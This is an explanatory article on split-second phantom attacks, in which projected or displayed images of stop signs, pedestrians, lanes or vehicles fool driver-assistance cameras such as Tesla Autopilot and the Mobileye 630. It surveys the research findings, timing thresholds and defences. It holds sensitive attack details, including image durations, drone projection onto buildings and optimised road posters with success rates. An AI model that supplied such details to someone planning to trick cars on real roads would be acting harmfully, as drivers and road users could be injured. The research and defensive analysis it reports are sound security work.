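# Split-Second Phantom Attacks on Driver-Assistance Cameras

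## Driver-assistance cameras and false detections

A split-second phantom attack shows a car's camera a flat image of a road sign, a person or a vehicle. The image appears so briefly that the driver may miss it, but the car responds as if the object were there. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) made a Tesla on Autopilot stop in the middle of the road by showing a stop sign for a fraction of a second in a video advertisement.

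Phantom attacks target a car's advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS), which warns the driver or controls speed, braking or steering while the driver remains responsible. Most of these systems rely on a camera behind the windscreen. Some add radar or ultrasonic sensors, and a few add lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A phantom is a depthless image of an object, projected onto a surface or displayed on a screen, that the system treats as real. How much harm it can do depends on whether the system can apply the brakes and how it processes camera images before doing so.

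### From camera frame to brakes

A driver-assistance camera that records 30 frames a second captures a new frame every 33 milliseconds. In that time, a car approaching a stop sign at 50 km/h travels a little under half a metre. Each frame goes first to an object detector, a model trained on many labelled road images. The detector draws a box around each thing it recognises and gives it a label, such as "stop sign" or "pedestrian", and a score for how well the contents of the box fit the label. The system discards boxes that score below a set threshold.

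A detection in a single frame is weak evidence, so a tracker compares the boxes in each frame with those in earlier frames. It links the boxes that seem to belong to the same object and estimates how that object is moving relative to the car. If a pedestrian disappears behind a lamp post for a few frames, the tracker keeps the pedestrian on its list for a while. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) put the usual limit at under three seconds. They also found that commercial systems use a different rule for how long a road sign stays in force, based on the car's position.

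Cars with several kinds of sensor use sensor fusion, in which software aligns the measurements in time and space and combines them into one estimate of the surroundings. Radar can confirm that something solid is ahead and measure how fast the gap is closing. It cannot read a speed limit or find a painted lane line, so the software relies on the camera alone for those. Designers must decide what the software should do when the camera detects a pedestrian and the radar detects nothing.

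In the final stage, the system turns the estimate into an action. For an obstacle, it relies mainly on the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car travelling at 80 km/h (22.2 metres a second) towards a stationary vehicle 111 metres ahead has five seconds. As the time to collision shrinks, the system warns the driver and then brakes if it can. For a stop sign, a car that acts on signs needs the distance to the sign and the deceleration required to stop there.

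Any of these stages can stop a false detection. The detector may score it too low, or the tracker may drop it because it did not last. Fusion may discard it because no other sensor confirms it. The planning software may ignore it because it lies outside the car's path, or because a stop sign makes no sense on a motorway. After that, the remaining safeguards are the driver and any limits the manufacturer has put on braking.

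Research on other attacks against the camera suggests that the checks that act after the camera matter considerably. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks* (2023) describes simulator tests of an attack on adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and a gap to the car in front, and stresses the role of drivers and basic safety mechanisms in preventing harm. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) also examined interventions by the driver and by automatic safety checks, and warned that these can conflict with one another. These findings apply only partly to phantoms. Emergency braking can slow a car when its cruise control fails to, but it cannot cancel braking that a false detection has already triggered. It may even be the function that the false detection triggers. Once a phantom has caused the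 car to brake, the main remaining check is the driver, who can press the accelerator.

### Systems that warn and systems that brake

These systems are usually classified by level of automation. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from SAE International, the engineering body that sets many of the car industry's standards, defines the scale, which runs from 0 to 5. PAVE's *SAE Levels* (2026), a chart from a public education campaign on automated vehicles, summarizes the levels. Level 0 covers warnings and momentary assistance. Level 1 adds support with either steering or speed, and level 2 supports both together. At levels 0 to 2, the driver must supervise constantly. From level 3 up, the person in the driver's seat is not driving while the feature is on, though at level 3 they must take over when prompted.

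Whether a system brakes or only warns is a better guide to what a false detection of a phantom can do than the system's automation level. SAE International leaves automatic emergency braking out of its automation scale because it intervenes only for a moment and does not take over the driving, and PAVE accordingly lists it at level 0, next to lane departure warning. A level 0 car may therefore brake hard without any action by the driver, or it may only be able to sound an alarm.

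| Function | Level | What it does | Likely result of a false detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic sign recognition, display only | 0 | Shows the driver the sign it has read | Wrong sign on the display |
| Forward collision warning | 0 | Sounds and shows an alarm | False alarm, to which the driver may react |
| Automatic emergency braking | 0 | Brakes when a collision is imminent | Sudden braking |
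| Adaptive cruise control | 1 | Holds a set speed and a gap | Unexpected slowing |
| Adaptive cruise control with lane centring | 2 | Controls speed and steering together | Unexpected slowing, or a full stop if the car obeys signs |

In May 2024, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), adopted a rule requiring all new light vehicles to have forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking for vehicles and pedestrians. NHTSA refined the rule later that year in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The version in the online federal code (eCFR), *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, applies to most vehicles built from September 2029. It defines automatic emergency braking as a function that detects an imminent collision with vehicles,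 objects or road users in or near the car's path and applies the brakes to avoid or soften it. The braking must operate at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead and between 10 and 73 km/h for a pedestrian.

Traffic sign recognition is already common. Wang and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023 and found that at least 13 had windscreen cameras for reading signs. In many cars, the function only informs the driver. In others, the car responds to the sign automatically, and they cite Tesla as an example. The same misreading can therefore cause one car to display a wrong number and another to stop.

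### Missed hazards and false alarms

A driver-assistance system can fail by missing a real hazard or by reacting to one that does not exist, and attackers can try to cause either failure. In a hiding attack, they stop the system from detecting a real object, for instance by putting stickers on a stop sign. Phantom attacks are appearing attacks, in which they make the system detect something that is not there.

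Better sensors or training data can reduce both errors, but with a given camera and detector, reducing one tends to increase the other. Suppose the detector gives a score of 0.6 to both a pedestrian in dark clothes at dusk and a photograph of a pedestrian on the back of a bus. With a threshold of 0.5, the car reacts to both, and with a threshold of 0.7, it ignores both. No threshold will make it brake only for the person, so the system needs other information to tell the person from the photograph.

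Waiting for more frames involves a similar trade-off. Requiring an object to appear in ten consecutive frames before the tracker accepts it removes many momentary errors, but at 30 frames a second this takes a third of a second. At 50 km/h the car travels about 4.6 metres in that time, a distance that matters when a child has run into the road. Requiring confirmation from a second sensor also removes false alarms, but the system then misses whatever that sensor is bad at detecting.

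False alarms are a serious design problem even without attackers, because real emergencies are so rare. At 30 frames a second, an hour of driving produces 108,000 frames, and nearly all of them show no emergency. A detector that falsely detected a pedestrian in one frame per million would do so about once every nine hours. Comparing successive frames removes most random errors. It helps less when the error has a steady cause, such as a picture that stays in view, because the detector is likely to repeat the mistake in frame after frame.

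The American standard sets requirements for both errors. The car must stop without touching the test vehicle or the pedestrian dummy. In a separate false-activation test, the system must not add 0.25 g or more of braking to the driver's own (1 g is the acceleration of gravity). That test, as set out in the eCFR, uses a steel trench plate, 2.4 by 3.7 metres and 25 millimetres thick, of the kind that road crews lay over excavations. A large piece of metal in the road is a reasonable test of radar, but passing it gives little assurance about how a camera will handle a flat picture of a person.

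### Phantom braking without an attacker

Phantom braking is braking for a hazard that doesn't exist, whatever the cause. Most reported cases involve no attacker. "Phantom" here refers to the absent hazard, but in a phantom attack it refers to an image that someone has placed in the camera's view.

The best-known complaints concern Tesla. NHTSA (2022) opened an investigation after receiving 354 complaints in nine months from owners of 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars. The owners said their cars had braked unexpectedly at highway speed while features such as adaptive cruise control were on. By the time NHTSA (2026) closed the investigation, it covered 695,000 cars, and the agency had counted about 25,900 incidents, most of them from Tesla's records. Typically the car lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds. The middle of that range, 15 mph in two seconds, is roughly 0.34 g, a noticeable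 deceleration. Drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator, and the agency identified no collisions.

Many of the complaints described sunny roads with shadows across them, and some of the data were consistent with Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from combined radar and cameras to cameras alone. This suggests, but does not prove, that the loss of radar caused the braking. The number of complaints is an uncertain measure because it rose with publicity about a recall and the investigation itself. Tesla changed its software in early 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. NHTSA closed the case without action, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but said this was not a finding that no defect existed.

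The Tesla incidents involved cruise control and related features, which NHTSA treated as distinct from automatic emergency braking. False activations of emergency braking have a worse record. Carrier Management (2024) reported in April that NHTSA, in an investigation of about 3 million Hondas, had received 2,876 complaints, and that 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents might be related. In a separate case covering about 295,000 Honda Insight and Passport cars, NHTSA listed three crashes and eight injuries. Such complaints do not establish causes, but they suggest that unwanted braking is more than an annoyance. The record is likely worse than Tesla's because emergency braking tends to be harder and more abrupt.

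*bAdvertisement* (2022), a paper on hiding road signs in printed advertisements, reproduces two accidental false detections in which one Tesla mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign and another mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. An attacker who exploits the same weakness can choose the place, the moment and the object that the car will detect. The accidental cases are good evidence that cameras make such errors on real roads and that the errors can make a car brake, but they are not evidence that anyone has carried out an attack.

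### The two systems first tested

The early phantom experiments used two products, one that warns the driver and one that can brake the car. The first, the Mobileye 630 PRO, is an add-on for cars that lack driver-assistance equipment. Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) tested it in a Renault Captur. Their paper, *MobilBye*, describes two main parts: a camera on the windscreen below the rear-view mirror, and a small display in front of the driver that gives visible and audible alerts. The system reads traffic signs and warns of an imminent collision with a vehicle ahead. Above 30 km/h it also warns of unsafe following distances, and above 55 km/h it warns of lane departures. Its pedestrian warning works only in daylight and, in the standard setting, below 50 km/h. The system can switch the high beams on and off at night, but it cannot control the brakes or the steering.

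Nassi and colleagues place the Mobileye at level 0. Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By 'Phantom' Images* mistakenly put it at level 2, alongside Tesla's Autopilot. The difference matters when reading the results, because a phantom that fools the Mobileye produces a false notification, and the driver makes any dangerous manoeuvre that follows.

The Tesla Model X's Autopilot is a level 2 system, which controls speed and steers within the lane while the driver supervises. The researchers tested cars with two successive generations of Tesla's hardware, 2.5 and 3. Unlike later camera-only Teslas, the Model X in the experiments also had a forward-facing radar and ultrasonic sensors, so in principle it could have detected that a projected pedestrian was not a solid object. The researchers could observe only what the Mobileye detected, but with the Tesla they could also observe whether a detection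 affected the car's motion.

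## Why a flat image is taken for a real object

A camera records the colour, brightness and direction of the light that reaches it, but not how far the light has travelled. In the simplest model of a camera, a point at height Y and distance Z appears on the sensor at height f × Y/Z, where f is the focal length of the lens. A pedestrian 1.8 metres tall at 20 metres therefore takes up as much of the frame as a 90-centimetre picture of the same pedestrian at 10 metres. In a single frame, the two differ only in details such as the texture behind the picture, its brightness and its surroundings. Several frames provide another clue, because near and far parts of a real scene shift against one another as the car approaches, while the parts of a flat picture move together.

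### What counts as a phantom

Nassi and colleagues define a phantom as a depthless image that someone uses to deceive a driver-assistance system. The attacker makes it from a picture of a three-dimensional object, such as a pedestrian, a truck or a traffic sign.

In January 2020, Nassi and colleagues had used a broader version that also included lanes. Lanes fit awkwardly because flatness distinguishes a false object from a real one only if the real one has depth. People and cars do, so another sensor could look for the depth that a projected pedestrian lacks. But a real lane line is flat paint, and a road sign is a picture on a thin plate. A projected lane line is false because no road authority put it there, which measuring distance cannot establish.

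The other half of the definition is intent. Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector, has labelled people in photographs on roadside advertisements as pedestrians. The detector makes the same error with these depthless photographs as it would with a phantom, but they are not phantoms because the advertiser is trying to sell something. The same photograph on the same billboard would become a phantom if an attacker displayed it to make cars brake. Intent therefore matters when deciding whether an attack took place, but a defence that has only the image cannot use it. In Futurism's *Tesla Keeps “Slamming on the Brakes” When It Sees Stop Sign*, a Tesla braked repeatedly for a stop sign printed on a billboard, with no attacker involved.

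A real stop sign on the back of a truck poses the opposite problem. A detector that labels the solid object "stop sign" is correct, but the car makes a mistake if it obeys, because the sign has no force while it is cargo. In the closest documented case, described in Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?*, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot displayed an endless trail of traffic lights on a highway while following a truck loaded with deactivated ones. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the episode. A depth check would only have confirmed that the lights were solid. The useful clues were that they were unlit and moving with the truck.

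According to OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024), driverless taxis stopped for Jason Carr, a content creator who wore a T-shirt printed with a stop sign to trick them. The sign was a flat picture on cloth, but the man wearing it was solid. Carscoops reports his suggestion that the cars may have mistaken him for a construction worker holding a stop sign, for whom they should stop.

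Waymo's cars carry lidar, and Waymo (2021) had written that lidar can help its software recognize when a stop sign is only a reflection in a shop window or an advertisement on a bus. Lidar can detect the window or the bus. It helps less with the T-shirt, because a person wearing a sign and a person holding one are both solid objects at the roadside.

### Patches, blinding and light in the lens

Researchers have fooled cameras in several other ways, which differ from phantoms in what an attacker needs and what a defence can look for. An adversarial patch, for example, is a pattern that a computer adjusts step by step until a chosen model gives the wrong answer. The pattern may look like abstract blotches, and its maker usually needs the model's internals or a similar model to practise on. Making a phantom requires neither because it is an ordinary picture of the thing the attacker wants the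 car to detect, and a person who noticed it would recognise what it showed.

Blinding attacks overload the camera. *MobilBye*, a 2019 study of the Mobileye 630 PRO by Nassi and colleagues, cites earlier work in which a laser aimed at a camera could permanently destroy its sensor. Software can detect that a blinded camera has lost its picture, but a phantom leaves the rest of the picture intact, so the camera appears to be working normally.

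The technique most easily confused with a phantom attack also uses a projector. Man, Li and Gerdes (2020), in *GhostImage*, aimed one at the camera itself and used lens flare to create false objects in the picture. When bright light enters a lens, most of it passes through, but a little bounces between the glass elements and lands elsewhere on the sensor, forming pale polygons that photographers call ghosts. A lamp produces a ghost of a single colour, but a projector sends out many beams of different colours, and the researchers found that these could form a picture inside the ghost. In one demonstration, the picture was a stop sign, and the object detector YOLOv3 labelled it as one.

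Automatic exposure strengthens the effect. A camera darkens the whole frame when strong light reaches it. Man and colleagues modelled this dimming as E/(I + E), where E is the ambient light and I is the light from the projector. If the two are equal, the real scene drops to half its brightness, and the ghost stands out more.

The method weakens with distance because the ghost quickly loses detail. At one metre it could hold a picture of 32 by 32 blocks, but at five metres only 2 by 2. When the attackers knew the camera but not the model that classified the signs, false signs succeeded 41% of the time at one metre and 10% at five. Patterns optimised against that model did much better. Outdoors, with the projector about four metres from the camera, optimised patterns changed how the model classified real signs in 51% of attempts at dusk, 43% at night and none at noon.

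A GhostImage picture exists only inside the camera, whereas a phantom appears in the scene, where a passenger could photograph it and any passing car might detect it. The GhostImage beam is so narrow, according to the researchers, that bystanders cannot see it, and the attacker must keep it on a moving target. Both attacks exploit the same weakness once the pixels reach the object detector.

### Matching features without judging them

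The Ben-Gurion researchers argue that object detectors take phantoms for real objects because the detectors essentially match features, and a phantom has the same geometry, outline, edges and colours as the real thing. They also attribute the error to training data that contained no projections labelled as fake.

Developers train a detector on road images in which people have drawn boxes around the objects. After each batch, they adjust the model to bring its boxes closer to the human ones. Training reinforces whatever cues reduce the mismatch. In ordinary road footage, nearly everything with the outline of a pedestrian is a pedestrian, so the outline is enough to identify one. A model could also learn that a figure with brickwork showing through its face is probably a projection, but this would not improve its results on images that contain no projections.

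This is an inference, because the researchers tested finished products whose training they could not inspect. If it is correct, a picture with the wrong outline should fail to fool the system, a picture with the right outline should succeed even without depth, and adding flat pictures to the training data should help the system reject them.

### Projected speed limits

*MobilBye* tested the first two of these on the Mobileye. Nassi and colleagues drove the car in a straight line at about 25 km/h while projecting a speed-limit sign onto a white screen, changing one property of the sign at a time.

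Colour made no difference to the system, which read every recoloured sign, including one in black and white. But it detected none of the seven wrong shapes the researchers tried, among them a triangle, a hexagon, a star and an arrow. It also missed signs less than 16 centimetres across. Detection distances ranged from about 5 to 16 metres. The researchers made 20 drives for each hour of the day and found that the projections could work at any hour, but worked best in the evening and at night. The system could detect a sign that appeared on the screen for a tenth of a second.

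They concluded that the Mobileye considers only a sign's shape. This supports the idea of feature matching but not the role they give to colour, at least in this product. Designers have good reason to give colour little weight, since street lamps, low sun and fading paint all change it.

The researchers also projected 21 speed limits, most of which no driver would ever meet, and noted what appeared on the Mobileye's display.

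| Number on the projected sign | Number on the display |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5 |
| 69 | 60 |
| 71 | 70 |
| 88 | 80 |
| 180 | 110 |
| 190 | 110 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 27, 43, 150, 160, 170, 200 | No detection |

In Nassi and colleagues' table, the system gave no reading for 15 of the 21 numbers and classified five as similar ones. The 15 missing readings contradict their statement that the system does not ignore incorrect signs but classifies them as similar ones.

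Those five suggest that the recogniser compares a sign with a fixed list of known signs and reports the best match if it is good enough. If it read each digit separately, it would have displayed 69 as 69, but it displayed 60, a plausible limit. Visual likeness seems to count for more than numerical closeness. The closest round number to 69 is 70, but a 9 looks more like a 0 than a 6 looks like a 7. Similarly, 88 became 80 although 90 is closer.

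Dropping the last digit would explain the results for 69, 71 and 88, but not why 180 and 190 were read as 110. Visual similarity doesn't fully explain the results either, because 150, 160 and 170 share their first and last digits with 110 and produced no reading. Only one outcome is listed for each number, so some of the pattern may be chance.

The recogniser therefore rejects many false signs, but it does so by checking how closely they resemble valid ones. A well-made projection of a valid sign passes that test easily, as the road trial showed. The researchers flew a drone carrying a projector in an urban area and projected a speed-limit sign as the car drove by. *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector*, the 2021 workshop version of the study by Nassi, Nassi and colleagues, specifies that the sign was projected onto a building. The Mobileye displayed a limit of 90 km/h on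 a city road where the limit was 30. Any other checks the system applied failed to reject a limit three times the real one.

### A projected pedestrian and projected lanes

In January 2020, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues reported tests on a Tesla Model X, in which a false detection could affect both braking and steering. In one test, they projected an image of a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove towards it with cruise control set at 18 mph (29 km/h). The car detected a person and slowed to 14 mph (23 km/h).

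Ben Nassi told Threatpost that when the team projected a picture onto the road surface, they had to distort it so that it would look straight to the car's camera. It would have looked stretched from elsewhere. The image had to match a person's shape only from the camera's position, as the feature-matching account predicts.

In the second test, the researchers projected lane lines that veered towards the other side of the road. Autopilot followed them across the yellow line into the oncoming lane. The driver then braked and took over, according to *How a $300 projector can fool Tesla's Autopilot*, an Ars Technica article reposted by Cyber@BGU, the university's security centre.

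These demonstrations show that a flat image can change a car's motion, though not how often it would. The phantom pedestrian's effect was also mild. The car slowed by 4 mph at low speed, far short of an emergency stop, and slowing a little for something that may be a person is defensible. Cyber@BGU published a sceptical article arguing that the Tesla had mostly responded reasonably. The article defended even the lane test result, on the grounds that an attentive driver is part of the design and this one did what was required. That defence is weaker because it depends entirely on the driver. Crossing into oncoming traffic does not err on the side of caution, as slowing for a possible pedestrian does.

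Tesla objected on different grounds, telling the researchers that it could not comment on how a car behaves after manual changes to its internal configuration, Threatpost reported. The team had used an experimental stop-sign function in another demonstration, which they left out of the January paper. They said they had not influenced the car's behaviour when it braked for the pedestrian or followed the false lanes. If so, Tesla's objection does not apply to either test.

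### Pictures of vehicles on the road

The Mobileye 630 PRO and the Tesla are now old designs. Many newer detectors combine the views from several cameras into an overhead map of the surroundings and place each object on it in three dimensions. Because they have to estimate where an object stands, these detectors might seem less likely to mistake a flat picture for a car.

Wang, He and colleagues' *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* tested six such detectors in November 2025. Its main subject was AdvRoad, a method for making optimised posters that look like ordinary road surface but cause a detector to report a vehicle. Such a poster does not look like a vehicle to a person, so it is an adversarial patch and not a phantom. For comparison, the paper also used plain pictures of real vehicles, which are much closer to phantoms, although they were posters rather than projections.

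The optimisation searches for a poster δ that maximises the sum of log p(y* | R(x, δ, t)) over many road images x and poster positions t. R draws the poster into the image at position t, and p is the probability that the detector reports the false vehicle y*. The sum covers many positions because the camera's view of the poster changes as the car approaches, and a driving system is likely to ignore a vehicle that appears in only one or two frames. AdvRoad adds a second model that penalises posters that do not look like road, then adapts each poster to the scene where it will lie.

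For the digital trials, the researchers took 1,000 images from nuScenes, a public collection of driving data, and inserted a poster at two places in each, which gave 2,000 attempts per detector. The posters measured 2 by 4 metres and lay 7 to 10 metres in front of or behind the car. An attempt succeeded if the detector reported an object whose centre was within a set distance of the poster's centre. At the loosest setting, 2 metres, the reported centre could be as far away as the end of the poster. The size and direction of the false vehicle did not count. These are the results for one detector, BEVDet with a ResNet50 image-processing network:

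| Poster on the road | Within 2 m | Within 1.5 m | Within 1 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Random pattern | 8.0% | 4.9% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Picture of a real vehicle | 30.4% | 22.8% | 15.7% | 6.3% |
| Optimised AdvRoad poster | 62.6% | 55.6% | 42.7% | 23.3% |

The 1.5% with no poster comes from real objects nearby that were wrongly scored as false detections. The most useful comparison for phantoms is between the random pattern and the vehicle picture. Both put a strange flat rectangle on the road, but the vehicle picture produced almost four times as many false detections. This is good evidence that the detector was responding to features of vehicles, and that it had not learned to reject a vehicle with no height, even though it estimated positions in three dimensions.

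At the 2-metre setting, the success rate of plain pictures ranged from 6.3% on the most resistant of the six detectors to 45.1% on the least resistant. The optimised poster succeeded in 49.1% of attempts on the least resistant detector, so optimisation added little there.

Plain pictures look even stronger when the attacker does not know the target model. Wang and colleagues made posters using one detector and tested them on others, without adapting them to each scene. Posters made with one version of BEVDet succeeded in 25.5% of attempts on one related model and 10.5% on another. Plain pictures of vehicles, which require no model to make, succeeded in 23.4% and 45.1% of attempts on the same two models.

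The absolute figures call for some caution. The researchers counted any detection with a confidence score above 0.1, a low threshold, and a car that reacted only to higher scores would react less often. The trials also scored individual images, without a tracker to discard brief errors, and did not test whether a car would brake.

The physical tests partly reproduced real conditions. The researchers built a platform with a forward-facing camera, trained a detector for it, and printed an optimised poster on banner fabric. They used the platform's lidar only to label objects for the training data. The detector reported a false vehicle in 49.4% of 344 attempts in sunlight and 28.3% of 276 in shade. The success rate was 40.2% with the poster creased, 43.8% with part of it covered, and 19.5% indoors. Overall, the poster succeeded in 500 of 1,378 attempts, or 36%.

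They did not test the poster at night or in rain, when they expected it to work poorly. They also did not print the plain vehicle pictures, so the 30.4% comes only from digital tests. The result shows that research models still have the weakness found in the products of 2019 and 2020, but it provides little evidence of how any current car would react.

### Whether phantoms are bugs

Nassi and colleagues argue that phantoms work because the models were never trained to tell real objects from fake ones. They do not consider this a bug, since nobody wrote faulty code and a programmer cannot fix the problem by adding an "if" statement, as is possible with many classic software vulnerabilities.

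Ars Technica's *Signs from above* describes a call in which senior Mobileye executives agreed that there was no bug, but insisted that there was also no vulnerability, no flaw and nothing of interest. They said the system had been shown an image of a street sign and had accepted it. They also objected to the word "spoofing", which they reserved for inputs that a human would not be expected to recognise as an attack. By that standard, a projected sign that looks obviously fake to a person would not count as spoofing, even if the camera accepted it as real.

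The researchers are right about the cause, since a recogniser that reads 90 from a projection on a wall is doing what it was trained to do. But their remark about the "if" statement makes the problem sound harder to reduce than it is. A rule that compared the sign with a map of local speed limits would have caught the 90 km/h reading, and *MobilBye* suggests checking signs against a database. Such a rule would not help with a projected pedestrian, because pedestrians can appear anywhere.

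Retraining is a more general remedy. An earlier optimised poster, with a single fixed design, had fooled BEVDet in 91% of attempts. In the 2025 study, Wang and colleagues added such posters to the training data and trained the detector for two more passes, after which the success rate fell below 2%. This supports the claim that missing training examples were part of the problem.

However, the detector had learned to ignore only one design, not flat images in general. AdvRoad's posters, whose designs vary, still succeeded about 20% of the time after the same training. Training the detector to ignore pictures of vehicles could be even harder, because they share features with the real vehicles it must still detect, but the researchers did not test this.

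The result is a bug if the Mobileye is supposed to tell the driver the speed limit, but not if its task is to recognise images of signs. Mobileye's executives came close to accepting the first standard when discussing cars that partly drive themselves. They told Ars Technica that the same image recognition would be good enough in those cars because the car could use conflicting inputs such as GPS to limit the effect of a false sign.

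## How briefly an image can appear and still be detected

A driver has time to look at a phantom that stays visible, such as a speed limit shown on a building or a picture of a car on the road. A split-second phantom appears so briefly, usually for under half a second, that the driver may miss it. Nassi and colleagues describe it as appearing for a few milliseconds, but the images that reliably worked in their own results lasted between about 100 and 500 milliseconds.

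The definition of a split-second phantom attack depends on the driver as well as the image. The researchers apply it to cars at automation levels 1 to 3, where a person in the driver's seat could notice the image and take control. A driverless taxi has no such person, so an attacker would gain less by keeping the image brief.

Earlier attacks, such as stickers and adversarial patches, altered how something looked and stayed in place. The Ben-Gurion researchers say these attacks target the space domain. They say a split-second phantom exploits the time domain, because the attacker chooses when it appears and for how long. The image itself can be an unaltered picture of a stop sign.

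That label identifies what is new about the attack but covers only part of it, since the picture must still have the right outline. Software processes the camera's frames continuously, while a driver also has to watch the mirrors, the dashboard and other traffic. The attack works if a picture can appear long enough for the car to detect it but too briefly for the driver to notice. The researchers measured how long the car needs.

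### A stop sign in 24 videos

Researchers placed a white screen 2 metres in front of a Tesla Model X and projected videos of a stop sign onto it. The projector showed 24 frames a second, so each frame lasted just under 42 milliseconds. In the first video, the sign filled one frame in every second and the other 23 were blank. It appeared in the first frame of the first second, the second frame of the next second, and so on for 24 seconds.

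The second video showed the sign for two consecutive frames at a time, the third for three, and the last for all 24 frames of a single second. Moving the sign to a later frame each second imitated a real attack, in which the phantom could appear at any moment. It also limited a video that showed the sign for k frames at a time to 25 − k presentations. The researchers divided detections by presentations to get a success rate for each duration.

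The Tesla detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds, or ten projector frames. *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a WIRED article reposted by Ben-Gurion University, rounds this to 0.42 seconds and gives an eighth of a second (125 milliseconds) for the Mobileye 630.

Both figures are whole numbers of projector frames, ten for the Tesla and three for the Mobileye. The projector could not show a sign for longer than nine frames (375 milliseconds) but less than ten, so the Tesla's score may have become perfect at any duration in that interval. The Mobileye's threshold could likewise be anywhere between 83 and 125 milliseconds, which would explain why Nassi and colleagues found in 2019 that 100 milliseconds was enough for it and that shorter displays failed.

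The sources disagree about how long the stop sign appeared in the advertisement that stopped the Tesla. Nassi and colleagues give 125 milliseconds on their project page, but Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) give 500 milliseconds in *Demo*, as does the team's later journal article. The shorter figure matches the Mobileye's threshold and is probably a mistake. *Demo* also describes the 500 milliseconds as nine consecutive frames, which would require a video running at 18 frames a second. At 24 frames a second, nine frames last 375 milliseconds, slightly less than the Tesla needed for a perfect score.

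### Fifteen detections out of fifteen

The perfect score at ten frames comes from 15 presentations. If the true detection rate were 82%, the chance of 15 detections in a row would be about 5% (0.82¹⁵), so the result rules out a true rate below about 82% with 95% confidence. A car that missed one such sign in ten would still have had about a 21% chance of a perfect score.

| Frames showing the sign | Duration | Presentations | 95% lower bound if the car detected all of them |
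|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 417 ms | 15 | 82% |
| 12 | 500 ms | 13 | 79% |
| 15 | 625 ms | 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 833 ms | 5 | 55% |
| 24 | 1,000 ms | 1 | 5% |

The evidence for each duration gets weaker as the duration increases, although longer displays should be easier to detect. The videos of ten frames or more contained 120 presentations in total, and a perfect score on them gives a lower bound of 97.5% on the detection rate. That bound applies to the average over displays of up to a second, so the rate at 416 milliseconds could be lower.

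These bounds also assume that the presentations were independent, but the car, screen, projector and sign stayed the same, and a new presentation began about once a second. In the 20-frame video, the screen was blank for only about 0.2 seconds between signs. If the car retained a sign for longer than that, an apparent new detection could have been left over from the previous presentation.

The conditions favoured detection because the Tesla had a close and steady view of the screen. It must have been stationary or nearly so, since at 18 mph a car would reach a screen 2 metres away in a quarter of a second. On a road, the sign would usually be smaller in the frame, and street lighting might make it harder to see.

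The experiment also used only stop signs. The WIRED article describes a Tesla stopping for an image of a pedestrian that appeared for a fraction of a second. But the researchers present the pedestrian as an ordinary phantom, not a split-second one, and the car slowed without stopping.

If the 416-millisecond figure holds on the road, a car travels only about 3.4 metres at 18 mph, or about 12 metres at 65 mph, while the sign is visible.

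### What sets the minimum duration

The camera's frame rate and exposure time set a lower limit on the phantom's duration. If the camera starts a new frame every T seconds and collects light for e seconds of each, a phantom must last at least nT + e seconds to be sure of filling n complete exposures. If it starts at the best moment, (n − 1)T + e seconds is enough. Between those two durations, the result depends on when the phantom starts relative to the camera's frames, which is one reason to expect the success rate to rise gradually with duration.

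*PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025), a study of flashing emergency lights, lists a rate of 36 frames a second for the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3. If the older Model X ran at the same rate, a 416-millisecond phantom lasted through at least 14 exposures. Even the single-frame phantom would have lasted through at least one if the exposure was shorter than about 14 milliseconds. The camera had therefore probably recorded the sign many times before detection became certain, and something later in the system must account for most of the delay.

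The 2019 paper suggests that the Mobileye failed to detect displays shorter than 100 milliseconds because of its camera's frame rate. If a single complete exposure were enough, that limit would imply a slow camera, running at 10 to 20 frames a second, and shorter displays should still have succeeded occasionally. The researchers ran only a few such trials, so they may have missed occasional successes. The result would also fit a camera running at 30 frames a second with software that required about three detections.

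A phantom that is present for only part of an exposure also comes out fainter. Some cameras take several exposures in quick succession and merge them into one frame, to capture both bright and dark areas. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026) describes an attack on this process with pulsed light, including tests on a parked comma 3X, an add-on driver-assistance device. With the light source 3 metres in front of the lens, the attack could make an object harder to distinguish in the video even when the average quality of the whole frame was largely preserved. Merging could also make a very brief phantom less clear, because the camera might combine exposures that contain it with others that do not.

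A fainter sign tends to get a lower confidence score, and this matters more when the system requires several detections. Suppose each frame has an independent 90% chance of scoring above the threshold, and the software requires ten detections in a row. A phantom visible for exactly ten frames then succeeds 35% of the time, and one visible for 15 frames succeeds 52%. If the software instead accepts any eight detections out of ten, the ten-frame phantom succeeds 93% of the time. Different combinations of scores and rules could therefore produce the Tesla result, and the experiment cannot show which one did.

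Requiring several detections reduces false alarms from things such as dirt on a lens, as Moiseev (2021) explains in *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”*, an article for the security company Kaspersky. He calculates that a car at 60 km/h travels a couple of metres in the Mobileye's 125 milliseconds and almost seven metres in the Tesla's 400 milliseconds. He thinks developers could accept this delay because braking distances are already much longer.

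### The cost of waiting longer

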